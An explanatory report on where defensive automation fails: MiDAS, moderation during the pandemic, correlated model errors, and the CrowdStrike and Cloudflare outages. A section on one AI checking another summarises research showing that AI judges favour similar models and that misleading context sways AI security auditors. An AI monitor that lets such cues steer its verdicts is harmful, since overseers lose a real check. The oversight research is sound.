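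The federal case went worse for the claimants. The district court saw strong evidence that MiDAS had violated basic due process, but it refused to let some 67,000 people sue as one group because the system had failed them in different ways. Some had received confusing notices, for example, and others none. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), an appeals court ruled for the two supervisors the remaining plaintiffs had sued. Chief Judge Sutton wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

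### Why it matters that MiDAS used rules

MiDAS used if-then rules written by people, not machine learning, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often defensive AI makes mistakes. The rules were also easy to understand and switch off once somebody examined them, while a learned model's mistakes are usually harder to trace to a cause.

Machine learning might have done better than MiDAS in other respects. A model that scores each case would let an agency send the uncertain ones to staff, whereas MiDAS treated an unanswered letter as proof of intent. But a model trained on the agency's own fraud findings would have learned to flag the same people for fraud.

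Michigan's experience is relevant to defensive AI because it shows the effect of removing people who could have noticed that something was wrong. The state did not have to remove them. The 53,633 cases come to about 115 per working day. At an hour each, roughly 15 of the 400 people the agency had laid off could have checked them all.

### When behaviour changed suddenly in 2020

Bank fraud models learn from examples, which makes them prone to error when customers change their habits. In spring 2020, lockdowns closed shops and moved much spending online within weeks. A model trained on earlier payments could flag a pensioner's first online grocery order as fraud. The bank would then refuse more honest payments without stopping any more fraud.

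Staff can correct this by raising the threshold for certain purchases, adding temporary rules or retraining the model on recent payments. Retraining is the slowest because the bank learns which payments were fraudulent only after customers dispute them. For the first few weeks, people have to judge whether the customers or the criminals have changed. Banks seldom publish their models' error rates, so it is hard to say how many good payments they refused that spring or how quickly they recovered.

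Michigan's experience that spring is better documented. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million unemployment claims, freezing payments. By then, according to BridgeDetroit, staff had to review every accusation of fraud, and the software still flagged too many other eligibility questions that only staff could settle. Checking the flagged claims at half an hour each would have taken about 150 people a full year. Restoring human review had made false accusations less likely, but people who had just lost their jobs had to wait for their money. *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) announced a replacement for MiDAS, which the agency was still using.

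### YouTube and Facebook send moderators home

YouTube's classifiers normally flag videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company had to choose between removing only what the remaining reviewers could check and letting the software remove more by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose to remove more videos, knowing it would also take down some harmless ones. It accepted an especially high error rate for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in a quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

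| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one. The 161,000 restored videos are a minimum for the number of mistakes, because nobody checked most of the removals that uploaders did not appeal. Applying the 50% success rate to all 11.4 million removals would give a figure that is far too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The true number is somewhere in between and could well be in the millions.

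YouTube reduced the effect on uploaders by assigning extra staff to appeals and mostly not issuing strikes, which count against an account, for videos that no person had reviewed. Wrongly removing a video also does less damage than seizing a tax refund.

In September 2020 YouTube began bringing back more reviewers. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as people, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube also uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, so a long period without those decisions could make the software worse.

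Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed in the 2020 lockdown quarter. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* (2022) reports that removals had fallen to 4.4 million by April–June 2022, with automated systems flagging 93% of them first. The automated share was nearly the same in both periods. The return of human review probably explains part of the fall in removals, though uploads and classifiers had also changed in two years.

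Facebook's results were more mixed. It removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in April–June 2020, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, partly because it had extended its automated detection to more languages. But it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-harm, because it had fewer people to review them. It had too few reviewers to handle appeals as usual, so its appeal figures for that quarter are a poor measure of how many mistakes it made. Losing reviewers can thus increase false positives in one category and false negatives in another, depending on whether the software is allowed to act without them.

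### Meta and TikTok replace moderators

The companies lost their reviewers unexpectedly in 2020, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now planning to use fewer of them. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside contractors, such as the moderators it hires through Accenture, and more on advanced AI. Meta (2026) argues that AI suits repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where criminals keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. It says it will deploy the new systems once they consistently outperform its current methods, and that people will still make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

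*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, which should save it billions of dollars annually. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

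Meta says that in early tests its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. The Decoder reports a more modest overall result, in which language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. These models are much better than the classifiers of 2020, so YouTube's experience with those classifiers does not reliably predict how often the new models will be wrong.

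However, Meta ran the tests itself, and an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. For example, a model that misclassifies a slang word may remove every post that contains it, which mainly hurts the people who use that word.

Some Meta employees think the company is moving too quickly and say its models have blocked or hidden harmless posts, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Heise also reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, and that it has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If Meta ran its tests on Gemini, it needs to repeat them on Muse Spark, which requires people whose judgements can serve as the right answers.

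TikTok has cut the number of its European moderators by 41% since October 2024 and relies on software for nearly all its removals there. Even at the 97.6% accuracy it reports, its automatic removals in the first half of 2026 would include more than two million mistakes.

### What people can still do

These companies cannot return to full human review. TikTok receives far too many uploads, and YouTube could not have checked all of its own even with its entire team of 10,000 in the office.

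Automation could also protect moderators, who spend their days looking at violence and child abuse. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. If AI can handle most of these images, fewer people have to see them, although the remaining moderators may see a higher proportion of the worst cases.

Human reviewers can realistically handle appeals. At ten minutes each, YouTube's 325,000 appeals in the spring of 2020 would have required about 110 full-time reviewers. But appeals help only people who know about the decision and can contest it. In Michigan, many of the accused had moved house or no longer checked their accounts, and on YouTube, users did not appeal 97% of removals. A company could find more of its mistakes by also having reviewers check a random sample of automatic decisions, including decisions to leave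 posts up.

Reviewers are also hard to replace once they have gone. YouTube could begin restoring human review after about six months because its reviewers were at home, waiting to return. Michigan stopped its automatic decisions in August 2015 and expected checking the old ones to take until July 2017. If Meta's models go wrong after its contractors have dismissed their moderators, Meta will have to recruit and train new moderators while billions of posts keep arriving.

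## Do separate AI defences fail at the same time?

A company with too few people to check its AI can buy a second AI to check the first. This helps only if the second system catches some of the attacks the first one misses. Likewise, a sector whose firms all run different systems gains little if those systems fail on the same day or miss the same attacks.

### How correlation weakens a second defence

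Suppose a bank runs every payment past two fraud detectors, each of which misses 5% of frauds. If the misses are independent, a fraud that fools one detector is no more likely than any other fraud to fool the second. Both then miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of frauds. If the misses are correlated, the share is larger:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same frauds. The term p² is the share of frauds both would miss if their misses were independent, and ρp(1 − p) is the additional share both miss because of the correlation. When p is 5% and ρ is 0.5, both detectors miss about 2.6% of frauds, about ten times as many as if their misses were independent.

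| Correlation (ρ) | Frauds that both miss | Share of one detector's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common, because some frauds are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of frauds are familiar and each detector misses 1% of them, while 10% are new and each detector misses 41% of those. Each detector still misses 5% overall. Even if the detectors err independently within each group, about 1.7% of frauds get past both, nearly all of them new.

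Correlation between institutions matters too. If 100 banks each have a 1% chance a year that their detector fails, the expected number of banks affected is one a year, whether or not they share a detector. If each bank has its own detector and the detectors fail independently, no bank is affected in about 37% of years, and five or more are affected in the same year only about once in 300 years. If all 100 share one detector, there is a 99% chance that no bank is affected in a given year and a 1% chance that all 100 are.

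### When everyone chooses the better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show that a shared system can do harm even if it never breaks. The paper borrows the term "monoculture" from farming to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

In the model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, going in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters, who rank the candidates independently of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. An invented example with two good candidates and one bad one shows what can go wrong. A firm's own recruiters rank the bad candidate first 20% of the time and second 30% of the time, compared with 15% and 34% for the algorithm.

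| Choice | Each firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate |
|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 24% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other uses recruiters | 20.3% with the algorithm, 24.9% with recruiters |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 24.5% |

Each of two competing firms does better with a hiring algorithm than with recruiters, whatever its rival does, so both adopt the algorithm. Both then end up slightly worse off than if neither had, because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice, which is the bad candidate 34% of the time. If both firms used recruiters, the second firm would get a fresh ranking and hire the bad candidate only 28% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if firms benefit from a fresh ranking and from a less accurate rival, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms will adopt and that will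 leave both worse off.

They did not say how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible set of choices is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by themselves. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The result holds if each source of advice is more often right than wrong about which of any two candidates is better. They consider this reassuring, but their measure is the average quality of the people hired, which does not capture the danger of 100 banks failing together.

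The hiring model also only partly applies to defence. Firms compete for the same few candidates, whereas one bank blocking a fraud doesn't prevent another from blocking one. But a second opinion still matters, especially for people whom a detector wrongly flags. A customer refused by one bank can try another, but that won't help if the second bank's detector makes the same mistake.

Hiring research gives some idea of how often separate AI systems could fail together. Bommasani (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, reran hiring algorithms to see how each applicant would have fared at every position, and found that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.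 About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so correlated errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, reached a milder conclusion. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but that people almost always had some recourse. Even rewording the instructions to a single model produced some variety. Fraud detectors also block far fewer people than the firms in Kim and colleagues' simulation rejected, so few honest customers should be locked out of every bank, though those few could suffer badly.

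### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected if they had failed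 independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers' different backgrounds gave little protection against making the same mistakes. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the faults found in other programs.

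The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that voting might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures occurred because the agents misread the same difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two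 defensive AIs that work from the same poor definition of fraud could go wrong in the same way.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three failed on 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed on less than one case per million. A second or third defence can be well worth its cost even if it provides much less protection than the simple multiplication would imply.

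*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or rewording the request. A bank that runs the same model twice with different instructions can therefore expect little extra protection from the second run.

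### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options on each multiple-choice question. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

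Models from different companies agreed on wrong answers almost as often as models from the same company. On the Stanford leaderboard, the difference was only about two percentage points after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more, with agreement rising by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Firms that each buy one of the best models may therefore end up with unusually similar ones. Even a careful buyer might miss the similarity. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

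These percentages show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. A fraud detector that only blocks or approves can be wrong about a given payment in only one way, so the relevant measure is how often two detectors are wrong about the same payment.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The figure probably overstates how similar the models' judgement is, because each model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 60% to every question for different reasons would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also several generations old.

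Buyers need a better guide to whether AI models are independent than the supplier's name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose one that doesn't require access to a model's inner workings. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed the answers from each pair of models together. Compression reuses repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together than two unrelated ones. They also corrected for how often each character appeared.

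They then gave the same models ten sets of questions with definite answers. Pairs whose writing had less in common shared fewer mistakes. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, shared mistakes fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is about half but still above chance. The relationship was modest, but it pointed the same way on all ten sets. A bank could use such a test to rule out a near-duplicate, but it would still have to run both models on its own past frauds to learn how often they miss the same ones.

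An evasion that works against one model often works against others. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which misleading context swayed the security verdicts of all eight models tested.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Some of this apparent similarity may only mean that certain questions are hard, just as two good students who study separately may both fail the hardest question on an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates would predict. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan had both helped raise the original concern, Garg through the study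 by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan through the 2021 hiring model.

Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their own method. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the models appeared uncorrelated. If every model in the sample fails a question, the method treats the question as hard, even if the models actually share a blind spot. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared once they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. A study of an industry in which all the models are alike could therefore miss the correlation entirely.

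When two fraud detectors miss the same fraud, the bank loses money whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson made this point about their programs, writing that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". In the earlier example, both detectors miss 1.7% of frauds purely because new frauds are hard to detect, and the bank loses as much as it would if shared training data had caused the same misses.

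The cause does matter when the bank chooses a remedy. If two models miss the same scams because they learned from the same data, a sufficiently different model could catch them. If a scam is hard for any model to spot, another model will not help much, and the bank needs a different kind of protection, such as a fixed limit on large transfers to new recipients. That limit has weaknesses too, but they are unlikely to be the same as a model's.

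All these measurements come from quizzes, job applications, forecasts and programming problems, not fraud or intrusion detection. Banks often train fraud models on their own customers' payments, which might make the models' mistakes less alike than those of language models trained on much of the same internet text. But the test questions didn't adapt to the models, whereas criminals look for weaknesses and reuse the ones they find.

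### When one AI checks another

Language models can be poor judges of models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own (an average correlation of 0.84). The correlation was weaker but still present after adjusting for each model's actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

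Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. More capable models are harder for people to check, so companies have more reason to check them with AI just as the AI checkers become less independent. A bank that reviews one model's decisions with a similar model could get a reassuring report but very little extra protection.

Letting the checker read the first system's output creates another problem. Liu and Gao asked AI auditors whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, using 916 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They attached notes in the style of a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others wrongly described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

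The false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by as much as 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same part of the code. The false warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, because a model that received one often looked for the check and found it. Liu and Gao saw this asymmetry in most of the eleven model configurations they tested, which came from four companies. When an earlier tool wrongly clears dangerous code, the AI that should catch the mistake is more likely to accept it, so their failures are correlated because of how the company connected the two systems.

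Telling the auditor to be suspicious of the notes didn't work reliably. The instruction that did best in early tests failed on new code. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were wrong, worked better. This recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and might have been due to chance. A simpler option would be to hide the first tool's verdict until the second has reached its own.

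Even separate detectors can't remove a blind spot they all share. Suppose each detector misses 5% of frauds, and 2% of frauds are of a kind that no detector can see. Two detectors together would miss about 2.1%, and three or a hundred would miss about 2.0%. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, derive a floor of this kind for AI agents in finance. They conclude that only measures taken in advance, such as limiting how many firms depend on the same model, can lower it.

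The paper's conclusion assumes that later review can't stop an irreversible action. This fits an instant transfer to a criminal who withdraws the cash within minutes. It fits a disputed card payment much less well, because the bank can often get the money back. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that a floor could exist but not how high it is for real banks.

### Making separate defences more separate

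Firms that train models on the same data won't necessarily make all the same mistakes. Training involves random choices, and sometimes a model gets a case wrong only because of an unlucky one. In such cases, training several models on the same data with fresh random choices can make it much less likely that all of them are wrong. If each of five models had an independent 30% chance of misjudging a particular payment, the chance that all five would misjudge it would be about 0.2%. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Reingold prove that, for certain kinds of learning method, the chance of joint failure shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

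Retraining does not help when the data lack the relevant examples. Suppose a type of scam makes up one in 10,000 frauds. A set of 10,000 past frauds has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on that set would have the same gap. With 50,000 past frauds, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in some cases, more data is the only remedy.

The theory assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Criminals break this assumption when they invent a scam that appears in nobody's records, so extra data protects better against rare attacks than against new ones. Banks could still reduce shared gaps by training on different data, although customers would lose some protection if this meant each bank learned from fewer frauds.

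### Sharing warnings without sharing weaknesses

Shared systems also spread protection. Security teams exchange threat feeds, which list malicious files and web addresses they have found. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Once one platform has identified a video, the others can recognise copies of it, even if they are too small to have built a good classifier themselves.

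Sharing warnings works best when the defences that produce them are different. If each of 100 banks has a 10% chance a day of spotting a new scam, a bank working alone takes ten days on average. If the banks detect scams independently and share what they find, at least one will almost certainly (99.997%) spot the scam on the first day and can warn the rest. If all 100 use the same detector on the same evidence, the chance that any of them spots the scam on a given day is still only 10%, and sharing warnings doesn't help.

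A shared detector does let its supplier fix a weakness for everyone at once. It can also protect against a criminal who needs to succeed only once. Suppose such a criminal tries the same fraud at 20 banks whose detectors each miss 5% of frauds. If the detectors fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one bank lets the fraud through. If the banks share a detector, the chance is only 5%, but a fraud that gets through works at all 20.

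Sharing a detector can make an otherwise unprofitable attack profitable. If it costs $100,000 to find a way past a detector and each bank yields $5,000, an attack on one bank loses money, but an attack on 100 banks with the same detector makes $400,000. Nagaraj and Lee argue more generally that shared AI becomes a more attractive target when the payoff from an attack grows with the number of users and the cost does not.

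Platforms that share a list of video fingerprints can also fail together. If one platform adds the fingerprint of a harmless news video by mistake, every platform that removes matches automatically will take the video down. People can delete a bad entry quickly once they find it, whereas a blind spot in a shared model is harder to locate and may take retraining to remove. Platforms can also limit the damage by having people review matches to another member's fingerprints before removing a video, although that requires reviewers with enough time.

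## What happened when a shared defence broke or was withdrawn

Attackers caused none of the three failures described here. Two large security suppliers, CrowdStrike in July 2024 and Cloudflare in November 2025, sent out faulty files that took down many of their customers. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, and defenders lost access to them within hours. Machine learning played no part in CrowdStrike's failure and only a small part in Cloudflare's. Anthropic's models still worked, but nobody was allowed to use them.

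### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's product Falcon monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. The software on each computer, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows. There it can monitor other programs, and malware cannot easily switch it off. A serious error in kernel software crashes the whole computer, whereas Windows closes an ordinary program that has one.

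CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor bring new code and machine-learning models. Between versions, the company sends out small files called Rapid Response Content, which specify what new attack behaviour the sensor should look for. On 19 July 2024 it sent out one of these files, Channel File 291, to collect data on new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

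CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between the file, which could test 21 values, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor had never had to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the sensor read past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was also built for 21 values, and nobody had tested a file that used the last one. According to the company and an outside review, an attacker could not have used the fault to take over a computer.

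CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. These included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, some of which went back to paper records.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so most of these computers crashed again before they could download a corrected version. Somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Repairing 8.5 million computers at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,200 people. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis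 Channel File 291* (2024).

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million. The worldwide total must have been higher, since Parametrix left out smaller firms, public services and most foreign companies.

The fault was in a Rapid Response file, not in Falcon's machine-learning models, which come with new versions of the sensor. A security product without AI could have failed in the same way. The outage is therefore good evidence that a shared supplier can disable many institutions at once, but not that AI makes this more likely. It is also weak evidence about deskilling, because deleting a file takes no expertise. Companies were short of people who could reach the computers, which is a reason to check staff numbers as well as skills.

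### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages from servers near the visitor and filtering out attacks. As part of this filtering, a machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, or automated program. Websites can choose to block requests with low scores, which indicate bots.

The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it takes into account. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and, at the time, sent it to its whole network at once. According to Cloudflare's (2025) account of the outage, engineers changed access permissions in the database that produces the file on the morning of 18 November. The query that listed the features did not specify which database to search, because it had previously had access to only one. The change gave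 it access to a second, so it returned duplicates, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

The software that read the file could handle at most 200 features, because it set aside a fixed amount of memory in advance to save time. Its programmers had not written instructions for a file that exceeded the limit. The oversized file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked low scores turned away real people as bots. Websites that did not use the scores were unaffected.

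The engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down too. The failures were intermittent because the database cluster was only partly updated, so every five minutes it could produce either a good file or a bad one. The engineers stopped the bad files and restored an old one at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and had everything working by 17:06. It was Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

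Some customers could not leave Cloudflare. Most customers who were not already logged in to its control panel could not get in, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed.

Some websites got back online during the Cloudflare outage by redirecting visitors to their own servers. The monitoring company ThousandEyes measured the effects in *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025). The first websites switched at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, and more followed through the early afternoon. They went without Cloudflare's bot filter and became slower, since visitors now had to reach servers that might be on another continent. When the social network X switched, the connection delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, while the delay from Seattle only doubled. Some websites returned to Cloudflare within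 hours and others waited a day or more.

These websites' fallback worked, although ThousandEyes did not measure whether bots or attackers took advantage of it. A large company like X has enough servers to manage without Cloudflare for a day, but a small shop may not, particularly if it uses Cloudflare to absorb floods of malicious traffic.

Machine learning contributed to the failure in two ways, although the model did not make a mistake and any program that reads a configuration file can crash when the file is too long. First, Cloudflare rebuilt the file often because bots change their behaviour to evade the model. Second, a model can keep running while its scores are wrong, as happened on the older proxy. Shelby's proposal to limit wrong answers as well as downtime is meant for this kind of failure.

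### Updating quickly or testing first

A file every five minutes is about 105,000 files a year. Even if only one in 100,000 is faulty, Cloudflare can expect about one faulty file a year. If it sends each file everywhere at once, the faulty one will reach every customer.

The usual remedy is a staged rollout, where a company sends a change to a few users, checks that nothing has broken and then extends it to the rest. If Cloudflare had sent the file to 1% of its traffic and waited ten minutes, the crash would have affected 1% of traffic for ten minutes instead of most of it for three hours. But every good update would also arrive ten minutes later, giving each new bot attack ten more minutes before the defence adapts. That delay matters little if attacks last for days, but it matters more if attackers can do their damage in minutes, as supporters of rapid adoption expect. Staged rollouts are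 also better at catching crashes than subtle errors. A model that wrongly blocks one more visitor in a thousand might pass the first stage unnoticed.

Before their outages, both companies tested software releases more carefully than the quick updates that counter new attacks, although those updates ran in the most sensitive places. Cloudflare released software in stages but sent out configuration changes within seconds. CrowdStrike relied on its automatic checker for Rapid Response files instead of trying them on running computers first, according to The Stack. It has since promised to test these files more and give customers more control over when they receive them.

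Cloudflare had not yet closed this gap when it had another outage on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw that attackers were about to exploit in React, a popular set of tools for building web pages. A change they made to a security tool took down 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. The bot model was not involved, which supports the view that hurried changes were the main problem.

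### What Cloudflare changed

In May 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished a repair programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Most of its configuration changes now go out in stages. A new system called Snapstone bundles each change, releases it gradually, monitors the network and reverses the change automatically if something breaks. Cloudflare says that if the bad bot file went out today, Snapstone would catch it before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

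Cloudflare has also begun splitting some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. For one of these services, the system that runs customers' own programs, updates go first to the copy used by non-paying customers. This protects hospitals and banks and is probably the right choice, but it exposes hobbyists and small organisations, which have the least money, to faulty updates first.

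Cloudflare also addressed its dependence on its own products. Its engineers log in to its systems through its own security tools, so an outage could lock out the people who had to fix it. Previously, only a handful of employees could use the emergency route, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways into 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 employees practised using them, because an unrehearsed route may not work under pressure.

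One of Cloudflare's repairs adds a new kind of dependence. The company has written its engineering lessons into rules, and AI checks all new code against them. When the AI finds a possible violation, a person must also review the code. If the AI misses one, the ordinary review may still catch it, unless the reviewers have come to rely on the AI's check.

### Choosing how a defence should fail

Engineers can decide in advance what happens when a defence breaks. It can fail open and let everything through, fail closed and block everything, or fail stale and keep using the last version that worked.

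| Choice | Effect on honest users | Effect on attackers | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | They notice little | They get through until the repair | A bot filter on a news website |
| Fail closed | They lose the service | They are blocked too | Large bank transfers to new recipients |
| Fail stale | They notice little at first | They gradually find more ways through | A spam filter or fraud model that the institution runs itself |

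In November 2025 Cloudflare's newer proxy in effect failed closed, blocking traffic when its bot check broke, although nobody had chosen that. Under the new rules, the proxy would reject an unreadable bot file and keep using the old one. If there were no old file, it would fail open, letting traffic through without the bot check, because Cloudflare thinks most customers would prefer a website with some bots to no website. Cloudflare has also decided, for each of its other critical products, whether failing open or failing closed does less harm.

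Failing open carries a risk specific to defence. If criminals know that a bank approves every payment whenever its fraud model crashes, they have a reason to make it crash. A bank could reduce this risk by approving small card payments without a fraud score and holding large transfers until the model is working again.

Failing stale is usually the best of the three for a short outage, but it gets worse with time. Suppose a fraud model catches 80% of frauds and, without updates, loses one percentage point a day as criminals change their methods. After a week it still catches 73%, which most banks could tolerate, but after two months it catches only 20%.

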